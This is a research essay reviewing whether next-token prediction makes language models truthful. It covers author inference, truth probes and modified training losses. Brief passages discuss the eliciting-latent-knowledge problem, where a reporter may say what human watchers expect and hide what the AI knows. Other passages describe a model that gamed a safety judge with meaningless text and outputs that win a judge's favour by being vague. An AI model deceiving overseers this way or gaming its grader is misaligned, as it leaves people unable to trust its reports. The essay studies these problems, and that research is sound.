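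For obscure facts, a model's size and how often its training data mention those facts predict accuracy better than its overall loss does. To find out whether a model has learned such facts, a developer has to ask it about them or measure its loss on the tokens that state them.

For common misconceptions, the loss doesn't even reliably indicate the direction of change. GPT-3 got worse with size and LLaMA got better.

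The number of false answers a deployed chatbot gives also depends on how readily it abstains. Pretraining loss may indicate how much the chatbot knows, but it can't show whether the chatbot will guess or abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

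## Would a perfect predictor of web text be truthful?

If training lowered a model's loss to the minimum possible, any false statements it still made would come from the goal of predicting text, not from failing to reach that goal.

### What perfect prediction means

Let p be the distribution of all text on the web. Aboulalaâ defines the probability of a passage in such a distribution as its relative frequency among all passages of the same length. A perfect predictor matches these frequencies after every context that occurs:

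q(token | context) = p(token | context) whenever p(context) > 0

A perfect predictor has zero KL divergence from p, so its loss equals the entropy of the text. Sampling from it one token at a time gives an exact draw from p, so errors don't build up over a long text as they can when a model has a little excess loss on each token.

The model therefore fabricates and repeats popular errors only as often as web writers do, but neither rate is zero. The web contains lies and made-up references. It now also contains a lot of text from language models, and a predictor of the whole web would copy the fabrications in that text too.

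A perfect predictor matches the distribution of web text in each context, but some contexts may be more common in users' prompts than on the web. If users ask about myths more often than web pages discuss them, they will get false answers more often than they would find false statements by reading pages at random.

### Four prompts

If the web has exactly one encyclopedia entry on an obscure chemist named Edith Marlow, a perfect predictor given the entry up to "Edith Marlow, chemist, was born on" assigns a probability of 1 to the date that follows. It is wrong only if the entry is wrong. A real model would probably have to guess, because it would have seen the date only once.

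Now suppose the web has equally common entries on three chemists named Edith Marlow, each with a different birthday. The model gives each date a probability of one third. Whichever date it writes is true of one Edith Marlow, but two times in three it will be false of the woman the user had in mind. The writer of each entry knew which woman the entry was about, but the model can't tell from the prompt which one the user means.

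The second prompt is a forum question about whether cracking your knuckles is bad for you. If 70% of the replies on the web are "yes", 70% of the model's samples are too. More parameters or more training can't change this, because the loss is already at its minimum.

The third prompt is the same question followed by "Answer from a careful expert:". A person would read this label as an instruction, but the predictor uses it as evidence about who wrote the next sentence, so its answer depends on what people write after labels like that.

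The last prompt is one that nobody has written, such as one asking an infallible oracle for the birthday of a woman no page mentions. Here p(context) is zero, so the conditional probability of any next token is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The loss contains no term for this prompt. Two models could therefore both predict the web perfectly while one answered "I don't know" and the other invented a date.

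Prompts with zero probability under p matter because nearly every long prompt is new. We could define p more broadly, as the distribution of everything people might write, so that every sensible prompt has a nonzero probability. But the KL divergence weights each context by its frequency. If a context turns up once in a trillion and the model's predictions there are off by 5 nats, the average rises by only 5 × 10⁻¹² nats. When a real model is trained to a loss slightly above the minimum, its behaviour on such prompts therefore depends almost entirely on how the network happens to generalise.

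### Predicting the author

Those who think a text predictor can be made truthful mostly rely on the third prompt. They argue that people write to express what they believe, so a good predictor has to infer what the author of a given text believes. A prompt can then select an author who knows the truth. On this view, the network is a simulator that can produce both honest and dishonest characters but is neither honest nor dishonest itself.

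Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels. The articles the network generated fell into the three types in nearly equal shares (31%, 33% and 36%). A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state after five statements. When he set the initial state to the average for the first type, 89% of the output matched that type.

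Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect such a model as a whole to believe anything, because beliefs belong only to the authors it imitates in a given context. Most of the encyclopedia's articles were coherent even though the encyclopedia as a whole was not, and training on prediction rewarded the network for distinguishing the coherent articles from the incoherent ones.

The same reasoning gives numbers for the knuckle question. Suppose a quarter of forum writers are careful and repeat any given myth 10% of the time, while the others repeat it 90% of the time. Overall, 70% of replies contain the myth. The perfect predictor applies Bayes' rule to whatever comes before the answer:

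| Text before the answer | Probability that the writer is careful | Probability of the myth |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 25% | 70% |
| The writer has just repeated a different myth | 3.6% | 87% |
| The writer has just rejected a different myth | 75% | 30% |
| "Answer from a careful expert:" | 90% (assumed) | 18% |

The last row depends on my assumption about who uses the label. If only half of such labels came from careful writers and the other half from people selling joint supplements, the myth's probability would be 50%. Developers could make labels more reliable by marking text with its source during training. But no label in this example can lower that probability below 10%, because careful writers repeat the myth that often. And if every expert on the web shares a mistake, prompting for an expert's answer will still produce that mistake.

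Andreas also cites as evidence the helpful prompt that raised GPT-3's score on TruthfulQA, but most of that gain came from evasive answers.

### What holds the truthful authors together?

A doctor and a historian may both be reliable without ever writing about the same subject, so a model can carry reliability over from one subject to the other only if their writing has something in common. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) use "persona" to mean a cluster of similar authors. They propose that models separate truth from falsehood by inferring whether a text's author has a truthful persona. They limit the claim to falsehoods that occur in the training data, so it doesn't cover birthdays that a model makes up.

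They tested it by training small networks on arithmetic. Each operation had a true meaning and a false one (addition and subtraction, for instance, so that 3 and 2 give either 5 or 1), and each equation began with the name of the agent who wrote it. In one version of the data, some agents were reliable about every operation and others about none. The network then gave mostly true answers when it predicted a reliable agent's results for an operation it had never seen that agent use. In the other version, each of the main agents was right about a different mixture of operations. The network then predicted false answers even for the most reliable of the new agents, because the most similar agent in training had been wrong about that operation.

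So for the third prompt to work, some writers must know the truth about knuckles, and the word "careful" must pick out writers who tend to be right about such things. For a perfect predictor in contexts that occur on the web, the web text determines whether it does. A real model's answer to a new question depends on the link between carefulness and accuracy carrying over to that question, which it may not.

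The evidence from a larger model is mixed. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, a chat model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. Its truthfulness on the remaining questions rose from 39% to 74% when scored by an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% when scored by the researchers. Training on ordinary trivia produced no such gain. But on a separate collection of misconceptions, training on the true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The TruthfulQA gain may also be partly due to Alpaca learning to prefer denials, a known shortcut on that test.

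### Can a predictor know more than its authors?

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that a model trained on human text can come to know more than the people who wrote it, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, the web probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer of a line such as "8,633 = 89 × 97" could start with the factors and multiply them, but the predictor sees the product first and has to find the factors. If the primes had several hundred digits, anyone could still write such a line, but no known method could predict the factors.

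A perfect predictor would get these lines right by definition, so it would state truths that no reader could work out from the preceding text. The same applies to the results section of a scientific paper. The researchers only had to run the experiment and report what happened, but a predictor has to anticipate the results from the description of the method.

Yudkowsky then says that the training task is harder than being a human. Readers objected to this because the difficulty of a task depends on how well one has to do it. Predicting text well enough to pass for a person is a much lower standard than predicting it perfectly. Another reply was that we can infer little about the loss a particular system will reach from the minimum of its loss function. I think his narrower point holds despite both objections, since log loss keeps rewarding better predictions past the human level.

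But greater knowledge doesn't make the second answer truer. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can guess and perform the mistakes of someone she knows well without being prone to them herself. A predictor that understood joints better than any doctor would still output "harmful" in 70% of its forum replies, because any other rate would raise its loss.

Astral Codex Ten's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this training with predictive coding, the theory that the brain builds a model of the world by constantly predicting its next sensory input. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who says that prediction can't produce knowledge. But someone who expects a hot stove to be cold can learn otherwise by touching it, while a language model that predicts "harmful" can be corrected only by text that someone else wrote.

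### Does the network mark statements as true?

A network might internally represent a myth as false even when its output repeats it. Researchers look for this with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal numbers. Several groups have found directions in those numbers that separate true statements from false ones across many subjects, which is puzzling at first because the loss has no term for truth.

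In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on the tendency of false statements to occur together. If a text calls the moon landing a hoax, it is more likely to claim next that the Earth is flat, so recognising the first claim as false helps a model predict the second.

They trained small networks on sequences that state two facts, such as a country's capital and a politician's nationality. With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that ignores whether the first fact was correct has to hedge on the second. When there are many possible answers, checking the first fact lowers the expected loss on the second by

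−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

Knowing whether a sequence is correct can reduce the expected log loss on that sequence by up to 0.69 nats when half the sequences are correct, and by up to 0.06 nats when 99% are. Log loss can therefore reward a model for using a signal for truth, even though the loss has no term for truth.

The networks first memorised the facts and only later learned to separate true from false. The simplest network compares its stored answer with the answer in the text. If they match, the two partly cancel, which leaves a shorter internal vector. The next step rescales vectors to a standard length. This stretches the remaining scores more when the vector is short, so the network becomes more confident about the second fact.

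Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence that false claims cluster in real text, using news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance (0.09% against 0.044%). But such labels usually record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so some of the clustering may come from accurate reports of events that were cancelled or denied.

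The larger difficulty is that "true" in the artificial data means the answer that occurs most often for a given subject. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the signal found in earlier studies as agreement with the majority of the training examples. The majority is usually right for the encyclopedia prompt, but such a signal would mark "harmful" as true for the forum question.

Learning which authors are reliable does help a predictor. In the table above, writers who reject one myth usually reject the next, so those who answer "harmless" tend to be right about other things, even though they are in the minority. A network could represent what most people write, what reliable authors write, or both. Only questions that most people get wrong can distinguish these possibilities, and a probe trained on capital cities doesn't test any such questions.

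*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) suggests that such signals also depend on context. The study replayed prewritten conversations to a model, including one in which the model takes on a role, describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The direction for factuality stayed roughly stable for general questions, but it inverted for questions about the subject of the conversation, so that factual answers registered as non-factual and vice versa.

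We would expect this if the direction tracks what is true according to the current speaker, which a predictor also needs to know. The result is only indirect evidence about pure predictors, because conversational models have usually had post-training. Still, it is evidence against being able to read the truth from a single fixed direction regardless of the prompt.

### The human simulator

In 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a related problem called eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. It may know that a thief has swapped the diamond for a picture, while people watching the screen see nothing wrong. Suppose its developers train a second component, the reporter, to match human answers to questions about the vault. The reporter might learn to translate what the AI knows, or it might become a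 human simulator, which works out what a person watching the screen would say. Both give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training on those cases doesn't determine which one the developers get.

We can be more certain which one we get with a next-token predictor. The loss compares its predictions with what a person wrote, so a perfect predictor simulates a human in every context that occurs on the web. We can see this from the forum prompt but not from the encyclopedia prompt, because the encyclopedia's writer knew the date. The expert prompt only changes which human the model simulates.

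Joshi and colleagues also used the arithmetic experiment to test whether the network represents the true answer when it gives a false one. They trained probes to read the true and the false result from the network's last layer just before it answered. For the least reliable agent, whose false answers the network was about to reproduce, a probe recovered the true result 93% of the time, compared with 48% for a probe on an unrelated operation. For the most reliable agent, a probe recovered the false result 79% of the time, compared with 24% for the unrelated operation. The network seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that the agent would give.

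That is encouraging for getting the truth from a model that outputs a myth, since further training would only have to change which answer the network picks. But this network had four layers, both answers were equally easy to compute, and its training data contained plenty of true results. The hard case that Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe is a fact that the AI has worked out but no human knows. Such a fact isn't on any web page, and developers can't label it to train a probe.

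### Meaning and indifference

One philosophical objection is that truthfulness is the wrong thing to look for in a text predictor. In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which lies in the relation between words and something outside them. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it cannot give a useful answer.

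The objection has little force against the first three prompts. The perfect predictor gives the right birthday because its probabilities are correct by assumption, whether or not it understands what a birthday is. The bear is like the fourth prompt because the earlier text doesn't cover either situation. The web covers far more than two islanders' messages, so an octopus with access to it would probably do well with bears. But the octopus still couldn't tell a user whether it is raining outside her window, because no text before the answer contains that information.

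Some results also count against the claim that models can't learn anything from form alone about the situations that text describes. Andreas reports work he did with Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye on models that read text adventures and simple laboratory instructions. Probes recovered the state of the objects in the story with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied it. After the researchers edited a model's internal representation of a beaker from full to empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. This shows that a model can represent the situation a text describes, though whether that situation matches the real world depends on who wrote the text.

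Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who cares about the truth because she wants to hide it. Hicks et al. prefer this term to "hallucination", which suggests that the model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it, when it produces true and false sentences in the same way.

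Indifference to truth accurately describes the training objective, but it is less helpful as a description of the output. Indifference is an attitude, and it isn't obvious that a model with no beliefs of its own, as Andreas describes it, would have one. The characters the model produces also differ in how much they care about truth. The third prompt may produce a writer who works hard to be right, while the second may produce someone repeating what his grandmother told him.

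The predictor's indifference to truth also doesn't determine how often its output is true. A thermometer has no concern for accuracy, but its reading still depends on the temperature. The perfect predictor's answer about Edith Marlow similarly depends on her actual birthday, because someone looked it up and wrote it down. On the knuckle question, the medical evidence affects the answer only through the 30% of writers who accept it.

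## Can a modified likelihood loss reduce false statements?

A model minimizes log loss by repeating the knuckle-cracking myth as often as writers do. Changing the loss can change which rate of repetition is best. Researchers have tried several changes that keep next-token prediction as the main task, and some reduced false statements in tests.

### Penalising chosen tokens

Log loss lowers the probability of a wrong token only by raising that of the token in the text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a direct penalty:

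loss = −ln q(actual token) − α Σ ln(1 − q(c))

The sum is over all unwanted tokens c on a list, and α sets the penalty's weight. A token's penalty is close to zero when the token is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 20% to Leeds, 50% to Hull and 30% to York after "Edith Marlow was born in". The next word in the training text is Leeds, and someone has put Hull on the unwanted list. With α = 1, log loss changes the raw scores behind the probabilities of Leeds, Hull and York by +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3 times the step size, and the penalty adds +0.2, −0.5 and +0.3 times the step size. The table gives the probabilities after one step of size 1, which is far larger than a step in real training.

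| Town | Before | Log loss only | Log loss and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds (true) | 20% | 45.9% | 52.9% | 25.6% |
| Hull (unwanted) | 50% | 31.2% | 17.9% | 31.8% |
| York | 30% | 22.9% | 29.2% | 42.5% |

The penalty makes the probability of Hull fall faster, but it also cancels most of the fall in York's probability, although York is just as false. Used alone, the penalty makes York the most probable answer, because the largest share of Hull's lost probability goes to whichever other town was already most probable. For Edith Marlow's birthday, putting one wrong date on the list would leave 363 other wrong dates off it.

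Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. They penalized tokens that had already appeared in the passage, which a program could list without human help. They trained a network on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia and had it continue passages by always picking the most probable token. In the ordinary model's continuations, 44% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The penalty, which they later also applied to the model's own continuations, cut repeats to 5.8%, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. People found the new continuations more natural than the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons, but nobody checked whether they were true.

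In one published example, the model trained with the penalty continues a passage about a basketball player with less repetition than the ordinary model, but no more reliably. In the ordinary model's text, he is named to the same college team on one date after another. In the other text, he joins the All-NBA First Team in February 2012 and becomes a finalist for the Naismith Award in March. The first honour is for professionals and the second is for college players, so at least one of these claims is almost certainly false.

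Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, came closer to the problem of false statements by penalising contradictions. They used an existing collection of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the second sentence followed from the first, was neutral or contradicted it. They trained the model with log loss on the first two kinds and penalised every token of about 110,000 contradictory replies.

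The ordinary model often rated contradictions as more likely than compatible replies, partly because contradictions reuse words from the earlier sentence. In one example, a speaker says that 12 years in real estate took up a lot of time. A near copy that changed 12 years to fifteen had a perplexity of 3.1, compared with 3.9 for a consistent restatement (lower means more likely). After training with the penalty, the figures were 17.6 and 3.8. Across the whole test, the share of pairs in which the model rated a neutral reply as more likely than a contradictory one rose from 18% to 78%, while its predictions of ordinary dialogue became only slightly worse.

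This test scored ready-made replies rather than text the model wrote, and it measured consistency, not truth. A chatbot that always said Edith Marlow was born in Hull would pass even if she was born elsewhere.

### Correct summaries against corrupted ones

A penalty on every token of a false sentence also lowers the probability of its harmless words, such as the first four in "She was born in Hull" when only the birthplace is wrong. Contrastive losses avoid this by comparing whole outputs. Cao and Wang used one in *CLIFF* (2021) to train models that summarise news articles.

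For each article they took two correct summaries, i and j, and several corrupted ones. The second correct summary was usually the first one translated into German and back. The network represents each summary as a vector, and s is the similarity of two vectors, from −1 to 1. The contrastive loss is

−ln [ e^s(i, j) / (e^s(i, j) + Σ e^s(i, k)) ]

where the sum covers the corrupted summaries k. If there is one corrupted summary and both similarities are 0.9, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.22 if the similarity to the corrupted summary drops to −0.5. Cao and Wang added this term to the ordinary log loss with equal weight. It changes the network's internal vectors and affects the next-token probabilities only through them.

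They made the corrupted summaries in several ways, illustrated here with a summary about an owl found in Flintshire:

- A program replaced a name with another of the same type from the article, such as Bettisfield for Flintshire.
- A language model that had not seen the article filled in a deleted name or phrase, which moved the owl to South Yorkshire.
- A summarisation model that had read the article received the start of the correct summary and wrote a new ending.
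- A summarisation model wrote a whole summary, and a program kept it if the model had given a low probability to the start of a name or number.

The last method relies on a pattern in the models' errors. One model gave a probability of 0.10 to the first token of "Manchester City", which was made up, but 0.92 to "Wayne" in "Wayne Rooney", which was true though not in the article.

The corrupted summaries have to be plausible because the training signal from each one shrinks as it becomes less similar to the correct ones. In the example above, the signal is 0.5 when the similarities are equal and 0.2 after the drop. Cao and Wang warn that summaries corrupted without reference to the article can drift off topic, which makes them easy to detect and less useful for training. Token penalties also have little effect on implausible errors. Penalising "bicycle" in "She was born in bicycle" barely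 changes a model, because it already gives that word next to no probability.

Cao and Wang measured factual errors, but only against the article being summarized. Three judges compared the contrastive model's summaries with those of a model trained on log loss alone, using 100 articles from each of two collections. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, they rated the contrastive model's summaries more factual in 31.3% of cases and less factual in 7.0%. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the figures were 20.0% and 2.3%. An automatic score of consistency with the article rose only slightly, from 33.09 to 33.35 on XSum and from 50.94 to 51.05 on the other collection. The contrastive model's summaries also contained slightly fewer true facts from outside the article.

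With the same corrupted summaries, the contrastive loss beat the token penalty on the automatic score in 12 of 14 comparisons for one base model. The careful corruption may not explain all of the gain, because a version that used summaries of other articles as the bad examples did about as well on the CNN and Daily Mail articles (20.7% more factual and 2.3% less). That version did worse on XSum.

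Ranking losses compare outputs by their probabilities. A common form is

max(0, m − ln q(better) + ln q(worse))

which falls to zero once the better output leads by a margin m. The result depends on who or what decides which output is better. BRIO, a summarisation method from 2022, ranks candidates by their word overlap with a human summary, which a single false name hardly changes.

### Dropping the most surprising examples

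Some training examples teach a model to invent facts. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) compared 300 news headlines with the text a model had to generate them from, and found that 35% contained facts that were not in the text. One headline about a Microsoft product, for example, included the word "Thursday" when the text gave no day. Log loss rewards a model for giving such headlines a high probability, which it can do only by guessing the missing facts.

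These headlines had an average loss of 34.3 nats, compared with 20.5 for the rest. Kang and Hashimoto used this difference in loss truncation, which has three steps:

1. Train on all the examples with ordinary log loss, until the losses become informative.
2. Keep a running estimate of the loss that separates the highest-loss examples from the others. For headlines, they set it to cut off the top 60%.
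3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for every example above the cutoff.

Ji and colleagues based a related but milder loss, TaiLr, on total variation distance. It reduces the weight of improbable tokens without dropping whole examples.

Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline came from the article. Headlines from the truncated model had a mean rating of 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the best ordinary method and 3.63 for the human headlines. However, Kang and Hashimoto also generated the truncated model's headlines differently, by sampling many and choosing from the tenth with the lowest loss. They didn't have workers rate headlines selected the same way from an ordinary model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the training loss.

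Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested truncation, without that extra selection, on five collections of summaries and simplified texts. They counted an output as a hallucination if it contained a name, number or date that was missing from the source. They also tried calculating the cutoff from the loss on names, numbers and dates alone. In a separate test, they kept the ordinary loss but deleted training sentences with unsupported details.

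| Collection | Ordinary loss | Truncation | Truncation by names | Sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% |

Truncation helped everywhere, but by very different amounts. Flores and Cohan found that the losses of clean and faulty examples overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them. Many Cochrane summaries contain the phrase "The evidence is current to", followed by a date that the source doesn't give. Most of that phrase is easy to predict, so the date has little effect on the total loss. Counting only the loss on names, numbers and dates halved the errors on Cochrane compared with ordinary truncation,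 but overlap with the human summaries fell from 37.6 to 21.8.

The assumption behind truncation, that unsupported details have higher loss than supported ones, did not hold on XSum. After one pass through the data, details that the article supported had a higher average loss than unsupported ones (1.35 versus 0.95 nats), although the difference was not statistically significant.

I expect this problem to be worse in pretraining, where there is usually no source text to make a true detail predictable. Edith Marlow's birthplace has a high loss because the model hasn't learned it, and dropping the sentence would ensure that it never does. Kang and Hashimoto acknowledge that truncation biases a model towards titles that are easy to predict. Those titles are probably accurate when the model has the article, but when it has to recall facts from memory, truncation would favor the common ones.

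Truncation could also make a model more cautious. Suppose that 5% of writers answer a question about an unknown birthday with "I don't know", and the model matches that rate and spreads the other 95% of its probability evenly over the dates. "I don't know" then has a loss of 3.0 nats, and each date has a loss of about 6.0. A cutoff at 5 nats would remove all the dates and leave only the "I don't know" answers. The model would learn to abstain every time, which would prevent false birthdays but also keep it from learning true ones.

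### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, rewarded abstention directly. They added a new token to the vocabulary to stand for "I don't know" and gave it part of the credit whenever the model's favourite token was wrong:

loss = −(1 − λ) ln q(actual token) − λ ln q(new token)

λ = ½ × (1 − q(actual token) / q(favourite token))

If the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "Leeds", the correct answer, and 0.10 to the town it rates most likely, λ is 0.4, so 60% of the target probability stays on "Leeds" and 40% moves to the new token. When the top-rated town is correct, λ is zero and the model trains on the ordinary loss plus −ln(1 − q(new token)), which discourages it from abstaining needlessly.

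The formula measures how far the actual token's probability falls below that of the most probable token, which isn't quite the same as uncertainty. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the actual date ties with every other date, so λ is zero and the training program treats the guess as correct. A real model's spread would be less even. If the most probable date had a probability of 0.40% and the correct date 0.25%, λ would be 0.19.

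Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open base model, on a billion tokens of ordinary text with this loss. On PopQA, precision (the share of the model's answers that were correct) rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. Training on the same text with ordinary log loss changed neither figure by more than 0.3 points, so the gain in precision came from the new loss.

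They also tried three methods that need no retraining. One abstains if the probability of the answer's first token is below a threshold. Another asks the model whether its own answer is true and abstains unless it replies "true". The third samples several answers and abstains unless more than half agree in meaning. The next table gives correct and wrong answers per hundred questions, with the wrong answers calculated from the published precision. The models abstained on the rest.

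| Method | PopQA correct | PopQA wrong | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.5 | 64.5 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| Confidence threshold | 20.6 | 11.3 | 41.1 | 17.3 |
| Model asked if its answer is true | 29.0 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 33.3 |
| Agreement among samples | 20.4 | 9.3 | 52.5 | 24.1 |
| "I don't know" token | 20.5 | 5.7 | 52.0 | 19.7 |

The new token gave the best results overall and needs only one answer instead of several. But most of the reduction in false answers was possible without changing the loss, because the original model's probabilities already contained much of the necessary information.

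The method has other drawbacks. Without the limit of ½ and the extra penalty, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on the new token everywhere. Even with these safeguards, training failed for the two smallest models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters. In long texts the new token tends to appear often, since many words are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to facts. Cohen and colleagues therefore ignored it when they tested summaries, so the method does not yet flag errors in longer writing. They suggest applying the loss only to tokens such as names.

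### Who or what marks the errors?

Each of these methods needs a way to identify bad continuations. Li and colleagues used labels from people, and Cao and Wang relied on the program that corrupted the summaries. Loss truncation uses the model's own loss, and the "I don't know" token method uses the actual next token in the text.

This choice matters a lot for the knuckle question. Suppose the model has already learned that 70% of writers answer "harmful" and the rest answer "harmless".

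| Loss | What marks an answer as bad | Resulting probability of "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | nothing | 70% |
| Truncation with a cutoff of 1 nat | a high loss | 100% |
| "I don't know" token | a mismatch with the next token | 74% |
| Penalty on "harmful", α = 1 | a person who knows the evidence | 35% |

Truncation drops the true answer, "harmless", which has a loss of 1.20 nats, and keeps the myth, "harmful", which has a loss of 0.36. With the "I don't know" token, the myth counts as correct whenever a writer repeats it, because it is the model's most probable answer. When a writer gives the true answer, part of the target probability goes to the new token. If each training step treats λ as a fixed weight, the model settles at 74% for "harmful", 20% for "harmless" and 6% for the new token.

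The penalty works better here because it adds information that the text's frequencies don't contain. With a weight of α, the probability of "harmful" that minimizes the loss is 0.7/(1 + α), so pushing it below 10% requires an α above 6. But someone has to label the claim, and a pretraining corpus contains far too many claims to label by hand. Li and colleagues' 110,000 contradictory replies covered only one kind of error in one kind of conversation. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) include changes to the training objective among the ways to reduce hallucination, but conclude that no single approach removes it.

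The labels also have to be right. If the people who wrote them believed the myth and penalised "harmless" instead, the same loss would raise the probability of "harmful" from 70% to 85%.

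## What happens when pretraining is given a signal about truth?

People can't label every claim in a pretraining corpus, but a post-trained language model can grade text much faster. Researchers at Meta have used such a model as a judge during pretraining, and an Alibaba-led group has used a list of known facts. Both methods give the model being trained some information about truth that word frequencies don't contain.

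### Grading the model's own continuations

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, argue that developers address factual accuracy too late, because post-training may not undo what a model learned in pretraining. When they train for factual accuracy, each step goes as follows:

1. Cut a web document into a prefix and the 128 tokens that come next.
2. Have the model write 16 continuations of the prefix, each up to 128 tokens long.
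3. Have a stronger model, the judge, check each continuation against the original text. It gives 1 point for no factual error, 0.5 for a possible error and 0 for a definite one.
4. Have the judge compare the continuations in pairs for coherence and general quality, and add each one's share of wins to its score.
5. Train the model to prefer the continuation with the highest score to the one with the lowest.

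Suppose the prefix introduces Edith Marlow as a chemist, and the original text goes on to say that she was born in Leeds. On my reading of the judge's instructions, it would give roughly these grades for factual accuracy:

| Continuation | Points |
|---|---|
| She was born in Leeds. | 1 |
| She was born in England. | 1 |
| She was born in Leeds and enjoyed sailing. | 0.5 |
| She was born in Hull. | 0 |

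This method can reward a vague statement as much as a specific one, so it encourages a kind of caution that log loss doesn't, and the model may stop saying anything useful. In an extreme case from their safety experiments, Tan and colleagues trained a model on its own continuations with no judge, and it began to write meaningless strings, which scored 99.5 for safety. The quality comparison in step 4 guards against this.

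### What improved?

Tan and colleagues took a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had ordinary pretraining and trained it for 2,000 more steps on filtered web text. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI about 86 times as large. The table compares the resulting model with the original and with one given ordinary further pretraining on the same dataset.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary further pretraining | Training with the judge |
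|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations of unseen web text | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| FActScore | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| HaluEval, questions | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| TruthfulQA, one true option | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
| TruthfulQA, several true options | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 |
| Weighted average | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |

FActScore and HaluEval are existing tests of factual accuracy, but here the judge compared each answer with the original model's answer and chose the more accurate one. The original model therefore scores about 50. The new model's average of 69.3 means that the judge usually preferred its answers, not that 69.3% of its statements were true.

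The factual grades seem to matter. When Tan and colleagues trained with the quality comparisons alone, the model's writing improved just as much, but its factuality average was 43.6, about the same as after ordinary further pretraining. The average also rose with the number of continuations per prefix, from 46.2 with two to 48.8 with four, 56.9 with eight and 57.6 with 16.

I am less sure what the average measures. Tan and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, a larger model with far more knowledge. It scored 66.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, while the small original model scored 26.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Yet the larger model's factuality average was only 26.3, because it won just 8% to 15% of the HaluEval comparisons against the small one. I think those comparisons must partly measure something other than factual knowledge,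 perhaps the form of the answers.

Tan and colleagues also trained models from scratch for 21,000 steps, but they tested those models for safety, not factual accuracy. The average safety score rose from 85.2 to 97.5. It is therefore still unknown whether a signal about truth works better when introduced early in pretraining.

### How reliable is the judge?

GPT-OSS-120B graded the continuations in training and also scored every test in the table except TruthfulQA. A model trained on one judge's grades can learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly rates highly, and the same judge will overrate them in the evaluation too. The biggest gain over ordinary further pretraining (63.5 versus 35.4) came on the test most similar to training.

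The judge's instructions for FActScore and HaluEval also say not to penalise an answer for being generic or leaving out details. A model could therefore win more comparisons by making fewer claims. Tan and colleagues don't report how many claims the models made, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from truer statements and how much from vaguer ones.

TruthfulQA avoids both problems because its multiple-choice score comes from the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. The gains over ordinary further pretraining were 6.2 and 7.0 points. They are real but modest, and this multiple-choice version has the odd-one-out flaw.

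Before training, Tan and colleagues compared possible judges on 200 passages of web text. The instructions were similar to those used in training, except that the judges had no original text to check against. GPT-OSS-120B labeled 42 of the 200 human-written continuations as containing definite errors, GPT-4o labeled four, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama labeled none. Some of the passages may well contain errors, but the counts differ too much for all three judges to be right.

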